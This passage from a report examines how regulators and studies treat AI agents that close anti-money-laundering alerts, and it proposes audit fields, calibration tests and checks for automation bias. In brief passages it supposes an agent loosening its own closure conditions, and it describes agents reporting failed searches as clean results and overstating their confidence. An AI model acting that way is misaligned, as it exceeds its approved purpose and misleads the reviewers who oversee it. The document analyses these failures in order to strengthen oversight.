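Under the proposal, FinCEN also generally would not act against a bank with a properly designed programme unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. This would protect banks from action over isolated mistakes, but automation makes the standard harder to apply. A supervisor could more easily find a systemic failure when an agent closes ten alerts for the same bad reason than when ten investigators each overlook a different suspicious customer. The number of missed customers is the same, but the agent will repeat its error until somebody corrects it.

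Under the proposal, auditors would test a programme against objective criteria and would not substitute their own judgement for the bank's. An auditor could check whether an agent had followed the bank's written conditions for closing alerts, but would have less room to object that the conditions were too lenient. FinCEN also said it shared the industry's concerns about applying model-risk principles to anti-money-laundering programmes. The bank regulators rescinded their 2021 statement on that subject ten days later.

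Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in July, as did a regulatory tracker by the accounting firm BDO (2026) in late August. FinCEN does not seem to have issued a final rule by late November. If FinCEN adopts the proposal unchanged, the rule will take effect 12 months after the final version is issued, according to Mondaq, so banks cannot count on its protections before late 2027.

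### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework for its own examiners and announced it in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI and its prospects, and the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of failure, the authority a bank has transferred to the software and the degree of human oversight than to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

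*OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the framework's four illustrative risk tiers. Tier 1, the highest, includes autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions and releasing a fraud hold, which lets a suspended payment go through. Tier 2 includes deciding how to resolve anti-money-laundering alerts.

In the tiers, "human-in-the-loop" oversight generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The OCC places alert disposition in Tier 2, which has a human-on-the-loop profile. In doing so, it has acknowledged that banks may let software resolve alerts while people monitor it, as happens in tiered automation and agent-led decision. The profile for Tier 3, a lower-risk tier, requires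 a person's approval.

The OCC's examples lend some support to automation but do not authorize it. They are illustrative, and the OCC has created no new requirements and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC neither prescribes a scoring formula nor assigns fixed controls to each tier, but it suggests that higher-risk uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy. The OCC has foreseen that a bank might let an agent close alerts, and it has told examiners to look closely at this use. Making approval mandatory might move the agent down a tier, though the data in an investigation are far more sensitive than those described in the Tier 3 profile.

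The framework also affects assisted review, because a bank that relies on a person's approval may have to show that the approval is more than a formality. Crowell & Moring report the OCC's concern that the human role might shrink to "a nominal click". According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the test for higher-consequence uses is whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per alert may have the authority to intervene but lack the information and practical ability to do so.

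The framework goes further than the older rules on changes to the model. Steptoe notes that a single round of validation may not be enough when an agent's behaviour shifts with a new model version, an edited prompt or a change by the vendor. Tier 2 includes AI that helps staff alter internal code or data access, as well as alert disposition. If an agent acts outside its approved purpose, examiners may treat that as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. An agent that loosened its own conditions for closing alerts would be acting outside that purpose unless the bank had approved the change. The OCC does not say that a particular officer must give the approval.

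An examiner who dislikes a bank's arrangement has limited power to force a change. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and FDIC have issued a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand for correction, only for an actual breach of banking-related law or for an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Carelessly approving alerts would not qualify on its own, but failing to file a SAR as a result could. Examiners can still question a bank about its arrangement. In October, the OCC, FDIC and Federal Reserve were asking banks whether humans remained involved in key decisions and how banks could shut agents down, according to Reuters reporting in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Those questions focused on cybersecurity, so they reveal little about how the regulators view alert closures.

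### The European Union's list of human decisions

The clearest rule is Article 76 of the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation (Regulation 2024/1624), which applies from 10 July 2027. It lets banks and other covered firms make decisions through automated processes, expressly including AI, on three conditions. The system may use only data the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. The customer must be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious transaction report. Certain decisions also require "meaningful human intervention" to ensure they are accurate and appropriate.

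Those decisions cover starting, refusing or ending a business relationship, carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, and raising or lowering the level of due diligence. Closing an alert is not listed.

Because of this omission, an agent that closes an alert and changes nothing else has not made a listed decision. But if it escalates the alert and automatically puts the customer under enhanced due diligence, it has raised the level of scrutiny, and a person must be meaningfully involved. The regulation thus protects customers from unfair treatment more directly than it protects the public from missed crime, although wrongly closing an alert is the more dangerous mistake for a bank trying to detect laundering.

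On the more natural reading, the word "maintain" in the article's list belongs with "refuse", so the article covers a refusal to maintain the customer relationship. A bank that continues to serve a customer after a routine alert has usually made no separate decision about the relationship. A supporter of assisted review could argue instead that every closed alert is a decision to maintain the relationship, which would require a person to take part in every closure. The point remains arguable until a court or the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority settles it.

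The condition on data could be harder for AI agents to meet than the condition on people. An agent that searches the open web may collect material that the bank had no due-diligence reason to obtain. Ongoing monitoring is part of due diligence, so transaction records and relevant adverse news should usually qualify, but a bank would need to limit the agent's searches to what due diligence justifies.

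The regulation makes a compliance officer responsible for reports to the authorities. It does not specify whether the officer must read each report before it is submitted, or how much drafting and analysis the officer may leave to software.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises with safeguards. Freezing someone's account will often be significant enough, but closing an alert on an honest customer is not. European data-protection authorities have advised that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The OCC has a similar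 concern about nominal clicks.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's fraud score if a bank's staff routinely close accounts because of it. Article 22 could still apply even though an employee takes the last step.

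The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but that entry expressly excludes software for detecting financial fraud, and no entry covers a bank's money-laundering detection. An ordinary alert-investigation agent therefore falls outside the high-risk rules unless the bank also uses it for something on the list, such as credit scoring.

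### The bunq cases

The Dutch online bank bunq challenged an order from its supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), to change how it checked customers. Bunq argued that it could understand its customers through data and monitoring instead of asking them the conventional questions when they opened an account. In October 2022 the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal sided with bunq on much of this, because the law set the required result and let the bank choose how to achieve it. The tribunal upheld some of DNB's criticisms, including over higher-risk customers.

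The dispute was mainly about customer checks, and the ruling did not establish that software may close alerts unsupervised, although advocates of automation sometimes cite it as a victory for AI in compliance. In 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million because in 2021 and 2022 the bank had not properly followed up signals of possible money laundering. The fine is compatible with the ruling, because a bank may choose an unusual method but is still responsible for the alerts that the method handles badly.

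### Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

Under the UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a firm must appoint an individual as its nominated officer. When someone reports a suspicion internally, the officer must consider the report in light of the information the firm holds and determine whether it gives rise to knowledge or suspicion of money laundering. An AI agent could prepare the evidence and suggest an answer, but the regulations require the officer to make the determination.

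The regulations do not specify who must resolve an alert before it becomes an internal report, so an agent that closes alerts determines in practice what the officer will see. The law on failure to report applies to people who know, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect something. It is hard to apply when software closes an alert that no employee opens, because there may be no individual who held the suspicion. The firm would still have to defend its controls, and the FCA could penalise it for weak ones, as it did Starling.

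The FCA has preferred to apply existing rules to AI, including the regime that holds named senior managers accountable, rather than write new ones. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 departs from EU data protection law by relaxing the restrictions on automated decisions that significantly affect people. Firms can make more of these decisions without a person, provided that customers can learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British bank could therefore automate some account restrictions and bring in a person when the customer objects. The EU's rule on ending customer relationships would not allow a bank to wait for an objection before involving a person.

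Notice 626 from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) requires banks to set up a single reference point to which staff refer suspicious transactions for possible reporting. The notice does not require a person to look at every alert. In November 2025, MAS consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk across the financial sector. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, and match controls such as human oversight to the rating. This resembles the OCC's approach, and an agent that closes alerts alone would need stronger controls than one that only makes recommendations.

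The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has pushed banks towards AI more openly. In September 2024 it asked them to study whether they could feasibly use AI to monitor suspicious activity, and to prepare plans for doing so. Under its anti-money-laundering guideline, a money laundering reporting officer still evaluates internal reports, and the reasoning should be recorded. A Hong Kong bank therefore has less freedom than an American one to decide against reporting without explaining why.

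All three follow the international standard that senior management must approve relationships with foreign political figures, including existing customers who take up political posts. An agent can gather the evidence for that decision but cannot approve the relationship.

In 2022, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, published principles for using AI in financial-crime compliance. They call for a legitimate purpose, proportionate use, technical expertise, accountability and oversight, and openness. Banks cite them as an industry standard, but they have no legal force. The principles make the bank responsible for what its AI does but do not require a person to close alerts, so supporters of all three views could endorse them.

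### What each regime permits

| Act | United States | EU, from July 2027 | Britain | Singapore and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | No person required; OCC examples assume monitoring | Not among the decisions that need human intervention | Not mentioned | No general requirement for a person |
| Filing a report | Duty falls on the bank | Compliance officer responsible | Nominated officer determines suspicion | Referral point in Singapore; reporting officer in Hong Kong |
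| Restricting or ending a relationship | No general requirement; OCC treats releasing fraud holds as critical | Meaningful human intervention for refusals and exits | Human intervention available on request for significant automated decisions | Senior approval for some political figures |
| Changing the model | Expected to be controlled, no named person | Not mentioned in Article 76 | Falls under general accountability | Covered by AI governance, no named person |

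Assisted review is lawful in all five places, as long as the person has a real role where the law requires one. Tiered automation also appears lawful in all five for closing low-risk alerts. Because the law does not generally require a person to confirm each closure, the case for assisted review depends mainly on how well people and agents perform.

AI agents have the most freedom to decide in the United States, where the binding rules would let them decide most alerts and even most filings if the bank could defend its process. In Britain and Hong Kong, an agent must stop once an internal report reaches the responsible officer. From July 2027, an agent in the EU could still resolve most alerts, but a person would have to take part in any resulting decision to end a customer relationship or change the level of due diligence.

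None of these regimes sets a minimum time for review or a maximum number of approvals one person can give in a day. A bank could send its officer 200 finished reports each morning and describe every filing as a human decision. Whether a supervisor accepted that description would depend on what the officer could see and whether the officer ever disagreed.

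## What the model should hand to the investigator

An officer who receives 200 finished reports each morning can disagree with one only if it contains something to check. The same goes for an investigator who confirms closures. A fluent summary gives a conclusion and some reasons, but usually leaves out which records the agent read, which it failed to get and which it never looked for. The reviewer must trust the summary or repeat the investigation. A bank can avoid this by making the agent fill in a fixed set of fields, each exposing a particular kind of mistake.

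### The fields

| Field | Contents | Mistake a reviewer can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed disposition | One outcome from the bank's list, such as close or escalate | Reasons that point to a different outcome |
| Calibrated probability | The chance that the alert deserves a report, on a scale the bank has tested | A proposal to close an alert that is riskier than most |
| Claims and sources | Each factual statement, with the identifier of the record behind it | Invented facts, wrong amounts, facts that rest only on the customer's word |
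| Evidence against | Records that point away from the proposal | A one-sided selection |
| Missing evidence | Facts the agent lacks that could change the outcome | A conclusion reached too early |
| Searches | Each query, with its source, dates and result | A misspelt name, a narrow date range, a failed query that passed for a clean result |
| Next steps | Actions that would settle the open points | A step that would not resolve the doubt or might tip off the customer |
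| Versions | The model, instructions and policy in force at the time | An outdated policy, or a run of errors that began with one update |

The model should always give the probability that the alert deserves a report, because an agent's confidence in its own proposal is easy to misread. At the invented bank, 98% of alerts are innocent, so an agent that is 95% confident in closing an alert is giving it a 5% chance of deserving a report, two and a half times the 2% average.

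The searches field needs four possible results: the query returned records, it ran and found nothing, it failed, or the agent did not run it. A summary can reduce the last three to "no adverse information identified". Of those three, only a search that ran and found nothing gives the reviewer information about the customer, and then only for the name, source and dates the agent used. An agent's log contains only the searches the agent attempted, so the bank needs a list of expected searches for each type of alert to identify any that are missing. Ordinary software should fill in the searches and versions from system logs, because a language model might describe a search that never ran.

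### One alert, written up twice

Suppose the invented bank's monitoring flags a florist's business account. Over nine days in June the account received four payments totalling $48,200 from a company called Larkmere Trading, and two days later the florist sent $45,000 abroad. The agent investigates and writes:

> The customer is a long-established florist with a consistent trading history. The incoming payments reflect the summer wedding season, and the outgoing payment settled a supplier's invoice. No adverse information was found. The recommended outcome is to close, with 95% confidence.

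Every sentence is plausible, but a reviewer can't check any of them without opening the bank's systems and starting again. The same investigation could produce this record instead:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed disposition | Close |
| Probability that a report is warranted | 0.2% |
| Claims and sources | Florist since 2016 (customer file K-03). Four credits, $48,200 (transactions T-101 to T-104). June income of $40,000 to $55,000 in each of the past three years (account summary A-12). $45,000 paid to a supplier (payment reference "INV 2207" on T-105) |
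| Evidence against | In earlier years the June income came from hundreds of small card payments (A-12). 93% of the new money left within two days (T-105) |
| Missing evidence | The invoice; the owners of Larkmere |
| Searches | Earlier payments from Larkmere, 24 months: no records. News about the florist: no matches. Company register, Larkmere: failed, timed out. News about Larkmere: not run |
| Next steps | Repeat the register search; search the news for Larkmere; look for the invoice in the customer's file |
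| Versions | Agent 3.2, closure policy 7 |

Both write-ups propose closing the alert, but a reviewer would have good reasons to refuse. The only source for the supplier's invoice is text that the customer typed into the payment. The register search failed, so nobody knows who owns Larkmere, the company that sent the money. The agent never searched the news for Larkmere either, so "no adverse information" applies only to the florist. The 0.2% probability is an average over thousands of alerts with similar scores, many of which may have no such gaps, so it doesn't show that this alert is safe to close.

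### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches what happens, so that about 5% of the alerts scored 5% prove suspicious. To test this, a bank groups past alerts by score and compares each group's score with the share that deserved a report. The invented bank might get these results when it asks a language model to state a probability for each alert:

| Stated probability | Alerts | Deserved a report | Observed share |
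|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,000 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| 50% | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 200 | 66 | 33% |

If the stated probabilities were right, 1,330 alerts would have deserved a report, but only 200 did. The ranking is still useful, because the share of alerts that deserved a report rises with each step in the score. The bank can keep the ranking and replace the probabilities, so that the investigator sees 33% for an alert the model scores at 90%. It then has to test the new probabilities on later alerts not used to set them.

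The lowest scores matter most for closures and are the hardest to test. Among 500 low-scored alerts, the bank would expect to find one that is suspicious if the true rate is 0.2%, and five if it is 1%. It has to investigate many apparently harmless alerts to tell these rates apart.

Some banks already correct the scores of conventional models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive and pass on the proceeds of fraud. Where the scores need correcting, they use Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past cases held back from training and uses it to convert raw scores into probabilities. The system raises an alert at a score of 0.8, and analysts confirmed 89% of its live alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules. Calibrated scores above 0.8 would produce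 roughly that rate, but it can't be used to check whether lower scores are calibrated.

A language model's stated confidence needs the same test, because the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that turned out to be valid and still open, it gave an average probability of 62% and solved 10%. The ranking was still informative, since a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that chooses the problems it rates highest will tend to choose those it has overrated, whereas an agent reviewing alerts doesn't select them this way.

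Models misstate their own accuracy by widely different amounts, and they can err in either direction. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested eight models on questions that combine text and images. Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and the worst model by 59.6. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models released up to early 2026. They scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Five models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to understate its accuracy. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A bank therefore can't apply the same discount to every model's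 stated confidence, and it has to repeat the test whenever it changes models.

In a test closer to compliance work, *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of as much as 68 percentage points. The researchers thought this unsurprising because the models had to reproduce companies' internal assessments from public documents. An agent that can see only part of a customer's file has a similar problem. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Models carry an internal signal of whether an answer is right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it.

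### Making the model cite its evidence

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a system that produces most of the fields above for the first review of a money-laundering alert. To collect evidence, the system first filters the available documents by customer, date, alert type and access rights, and ranks those that remain using a search by meaning. It then takes a set number of items of each kind, including policy guidance, customer details, transactions and similar past cases. Every item has a permanent identifier.

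A language model then fills in a structured form, following rules that Torres and colleagues call an output contract. The form includes a recommendation to dismiss, monitor or escalate the alert, a confidence level and suggested next steps. Each paragraph of reasoning must cite at least one evidence item, and supporting evidence must be listed separately from contradicting or missing evidence. A verification program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If a check fails, the program returns the errors to be fixed and the model tries again.

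The system then runs counterfactual checks to test whether the stated reasons affected the recommendation. A model may cite a suspicious payment but recommend escalation for some other reason, so the system removes the payment from the evidence and runs the model again. If the payment mattered, the model should stop citing it and adjust its reasons or recommendation. The system also changes facts, for example by lowering a counterparty's risk rating, and looks for small, plausible changes that reverse the recommendation. In the florist's case, a bank could delete the payment reference that mentions an invoice. If the agent still wrote that the payment settled an invoice, its claim did not depend on the record it cited.

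Torres and colleagues compared the full system with simpler ones:

| System | Precision-recall area | Escalation F1 | Citation validity | Evidence support | Counterfactual faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | – | – |
| Machine learning on alert data | 0.63 | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Machine learning on payment networks | 0.69 | 0.56 | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
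| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Escalation F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Of the alerts that the full system escalated, 53% were suspicious (precision), and it escalated 75% of all suspicious alerts (recall). Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.53 × 0.75 / (0.53 + 0.75), or 0.62. The system missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the 22% that the fixed rules missed. At the invented bank, missing a quarter would mean missing 50 of the 200 alerts that deserve a report.

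The precision-recall area summarises how well a system ranks alerts across all possible cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of cases that are suspicious. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) that share was about 0.0012, so a model with an area of 0.04 scored more than 30 times higher than a random ranking would. Torres and colleagues don't give the share for their test alerts, so their area of 0.75 is hard to interpret. Precision also depends on this share. If a tenth of their alerts were suspicious, the same system would have a precision of about 17% at the invented bank, where only 2% of alerts are suspicious.

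Citation validity is the share of cited identifiers that exist in the evidence the model received. At 0.98, few citations are invented, but a real record may not support the sentence that cites it. Evidence support is the share of sentences whose names, amounts and other details appear in the evidence they cite. At 0.88, about one sentence in eight fails. A sentence that passes can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correctly quoted amount.

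Counterfactual faithfulness measures how often the model reacts properly when the system removes an important piece of evidence. The score was 0.76, so the model failed in about a quarter of the tests. A bank that runs such tests has to decide what a proper reaction is in each case, because a well-supported recommendation should still hold after one record is removed.

All these results come from synthetic data. One dataset, SynthAML, contains 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's records, and the other data come from a simulator called AMLSim. Torres and colleagues also created the policy documents and case notes that the system retrieves, so the evidence was probably tidier than a bank's files. They don't name the language models, and they report one figure per measure with no margin of error, so the rise in precision-recall area from 0.71 to 0.75 could be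 noise. The jump in citation validity from 0.62 to 0.96 is easier to believe, because a program that rejects invented citations should raise that figure.

A citation's usefulness also depends on what it refers to. OCBC's system uses a language model to explain each alert as a list of red flags, reasons and references, but the references are to the ten inputs that most influenced the score, such as the ratio of money received to money sent. An analyst can see from them why the score is high, but can't follow them to the payments themselves.

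### Empty searches and early closures

Torres and colleagues gave the model its evidence, but an agent that chooses its own searches can fail earlier, while gathering evidence. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied this with computer-security alerts in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (a SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles such alerts). They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack in several stages. Agents started from a single alert and had to search for the surrounding evidence before they dismissed or escalated it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack.

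Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. ReAct, a design in which each search result guides the next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise, but none of the designs checked whether the agent had searched enough before it closed an alert. This flaw is easy to overlook because closing an alert after empty searches was usually correct (937 times right and 211 times wrong across the five designs).

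Having the agent review its own work made its decisions worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. Four of the five designs also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. A bank would want the opposite, since an investigator will review an escalated alert but perhaps nobody will review a dismissed one.

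Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent investigates and proposes an outcome. Another agent challenges the proposal without seeing the investigator's private reasoning, and a judge decides or orders more searches. The log shows whether each search returned records, found nothing or failed. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was complete enough. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

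In one case, the investigating agent proposed escalation with 0.95 confidence because an account had logged in seven times in three minutes. The challenger pointed out that the log showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert. The evidence-against field is meant to give a human reviewer the same kind of objection.

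The debate between agents may not account for most of AIDA's results. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone reached an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, and the difference was not statistically significant. The agent alone also processed less than a fifth as much text. It still kept the log and followed the instruction to treat a search with no results as an open question, so a bank might get much of the benefit from those two measures.

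The percentages won't carry over to banks. Attack alerts made up 18% of the sample, most of them came from two detection rules, and the researchers knew which activity belonged to the attack. A bank rarely learns for certain whether a customer was laundering money, and another bank may hold the decisive records. But the agent's task is similar in both fields, because most alerts are harmless, the agent chooses where to look, and closing an alert usually ends the inquiry. A bank can test for the same weakness by comparing how often its agent closes known suspicious alerts after empty searches and after searches that return records.

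### Evidence the agent never found or left out

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real financial crime, using 24 cryptocurrency security incidents from 2018 to 2025 with 5.05 million transfers on the public Ethereum blockchain. The agent started each case with a few known transfers and had up to 50 rounds of searching to find the rest. With GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, on average 81% of the transfers the agent submitted were correct, and it found 60% of those it should have found.

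In the three largest cases, the agent found less than 2% of the relevant transfers, although over 85% of the transfers it submitted were correct. For the theft from the exchange Bybit, it submitted 2,085 transfers, 94% of them correct, but the case contained 199,518. Its searches had returned only 2.2% of the relevant transfers before it stopped. A reviewer who checked every cited transfer would find few errors and could easily miss that 99% of the case was absent. The reviewer can tell how much of the case the agent left unexplored only from the searches and missing-evidence fields.

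The agent also left out relevant transfers that it had found. In the BadgerDAO case, its searches returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted six transfers, of which only one was correct. In 36 runs of four models on three smaller cases, Fu and colleagues found that 97.63% of the missed transfers had appeared in search results. Some omissions were reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that the agent found but left out had a value of zero.

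Fu and colleagues suggest recording unexplored branches and deliberate exclusions. In a bank's record, leads the agent didn't follow belong under missing evidence. Records it read and set aside belong beside the searches that returned them, with a short reason, so that a reviewer can tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

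## Do investigators catch the model's mistakes?

A record of the agent's searches and omissions protects a bank only if an investigator reads it and acts on it. Supporters of assisted review assume investigators will. The main reason to doubt this is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

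*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. If the florist was laundering money, closing the alert on the agent's recommendation would be an error of commission. Failing to ask about Larkmere's owners because the agent's summary did not mention them would be an error of omission.

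Ordinary logs don't distinguish careful agreement from automatic agreement, so researchers measure automation bias with cases whose answers they already know.

### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

In two experiments, the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer. Researchers from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, worked on both experiments. The retailer's machine-learning model automatically approved low-scoring purchases and declined the highest-scoring ones. Analysts decided on the purchases in between, where the model was least certain.

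In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had analysts accept or decline 1,300 past transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysts worked in a fixed order, judging 200 transactions from the payment details and customer history alone, then 200 with the model's fraud score added, then 900 with the score and an explanation of it. Each explanation listed the six facts that had most influenced the score, coloured red or green according to whether they raised or lowered it. Three programs, LIME, TreeInterpreter and SHAP, generated the explanations for 300 transactions each.

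| 2021: what the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest purchases declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

With the score, the analysts worked 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than a coin toss. The fall in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up in about 8% of such experiments if the score had no effect. The result is significant at the 10% cut-off Jesus and colleagues used, but not at the more common 5%. The analysts also agreed with one another less often when they saw the score (63% of the time, down from 77%), although they had only about 25 transactions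 in common at each stage.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work. They kept fraud at its actual rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a transaction to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 transactions, and no analyst saw one they had judged before. The researchers also added two kinds of dummy explanation, one listing facts picked at random and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as whether the amount contained a 4. The analysts again saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations.

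| 2022: what the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Honest purchases declined | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
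| With random explanations | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant explanations | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy (p = 0.03) and cut the average time by 28 seconds. But most of that saving comes from an assumption. Amarasinghe and colleagues add 600 seconds for every escalation to allow for the senior analyst's work. Escalations fell by 3.7 percentage points, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds, so the analysts themselves were only about six seconds faster.

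None of the explanations significantly improved decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Random explanations did about as well as real ones. The real ones did make the analysts more confident. With LIME, the analysts said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone.

### Higher accuracy, no more fraud caught

The 2022 table shows why a bank should not judge a screen by accuracy. About 75 of the 500 transactions in each condition were fraudulent. With data only, the analysts caught about 36 of the frauds and declined about 80 honest purchases. With the score, they caught about 37 and declined 51. Almost all of the improvement in accuracy came from declining fewer honest purchases.

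With LIME, the analysts had their highest accuracy but caught only about 29 frauds, seven fewer than with data only. Accuracy rose because they declined about 46 fewer honest purchases. Each condition contained so few frauds that the drop in fraud caught could be chance. Approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate, which is higher than any row in the table.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured lost revenue. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the transaction's value and a wrongly declined purchase as 0.8 times its value. Losses were 9.5% of possible revenue with data only, 8.9% with the score and 11.6% with LIME, but none of these differences was statistically significant. It is harder for a bank to estimate the loss from an unreported launderer, but it can at least publish, alongside the accuracy figure, the share of suspicious alerts caught.

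### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to their more realistic design, including the fraud rate. Accuracy depends on the fraud rate, but that alone can't explain the reversal. If the analysts had made errors at the 2021 rates on a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% without the score and 72% with it. At the 2022 error rates on a sample that was half fraudulent, it would have been about 65% without the score and 69% with it. The score still lowers accuracy in the 2021 experiment and raises it in the 2022 one, so either the analysts used it differently or chance produced some of the gap.

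The fraud rate may have changed how the analysts used the model's scores. Jesus and colleagues had oversampled fraud, so each score signalled a higher risk than it did in the analysts' daily work. An analyst who read the scores in the usual way would have let too much fraud through, which fits the fall in fraud caught from 36% to 25%. In 2022 the scores had their usual meaning, and the analysts could escalate a purchase when in doubt. They had also done the exercise once before.

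Practice also matters within each experiment. The analysts always judged the data-only transactions first, so they had already had some practice when they saw a score, and this may explain some of the gain in speed and accuracy in 2022. The researchers assigned transactions to conditions at random, which prevents one stage from getting easier cases but doesn't remove the effect of practice. The dummy explanations came last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then.

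The experiments agree more closely about explanations, since neither found that listing the inputs behind a score helps analysts decide. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 study as having found a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, reported that no explanation was significantly better than the score alone. Neither experiment reported separately what analysts did when the score was misleading, so they don't measure automation bias directly.

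### When the language model is wrong

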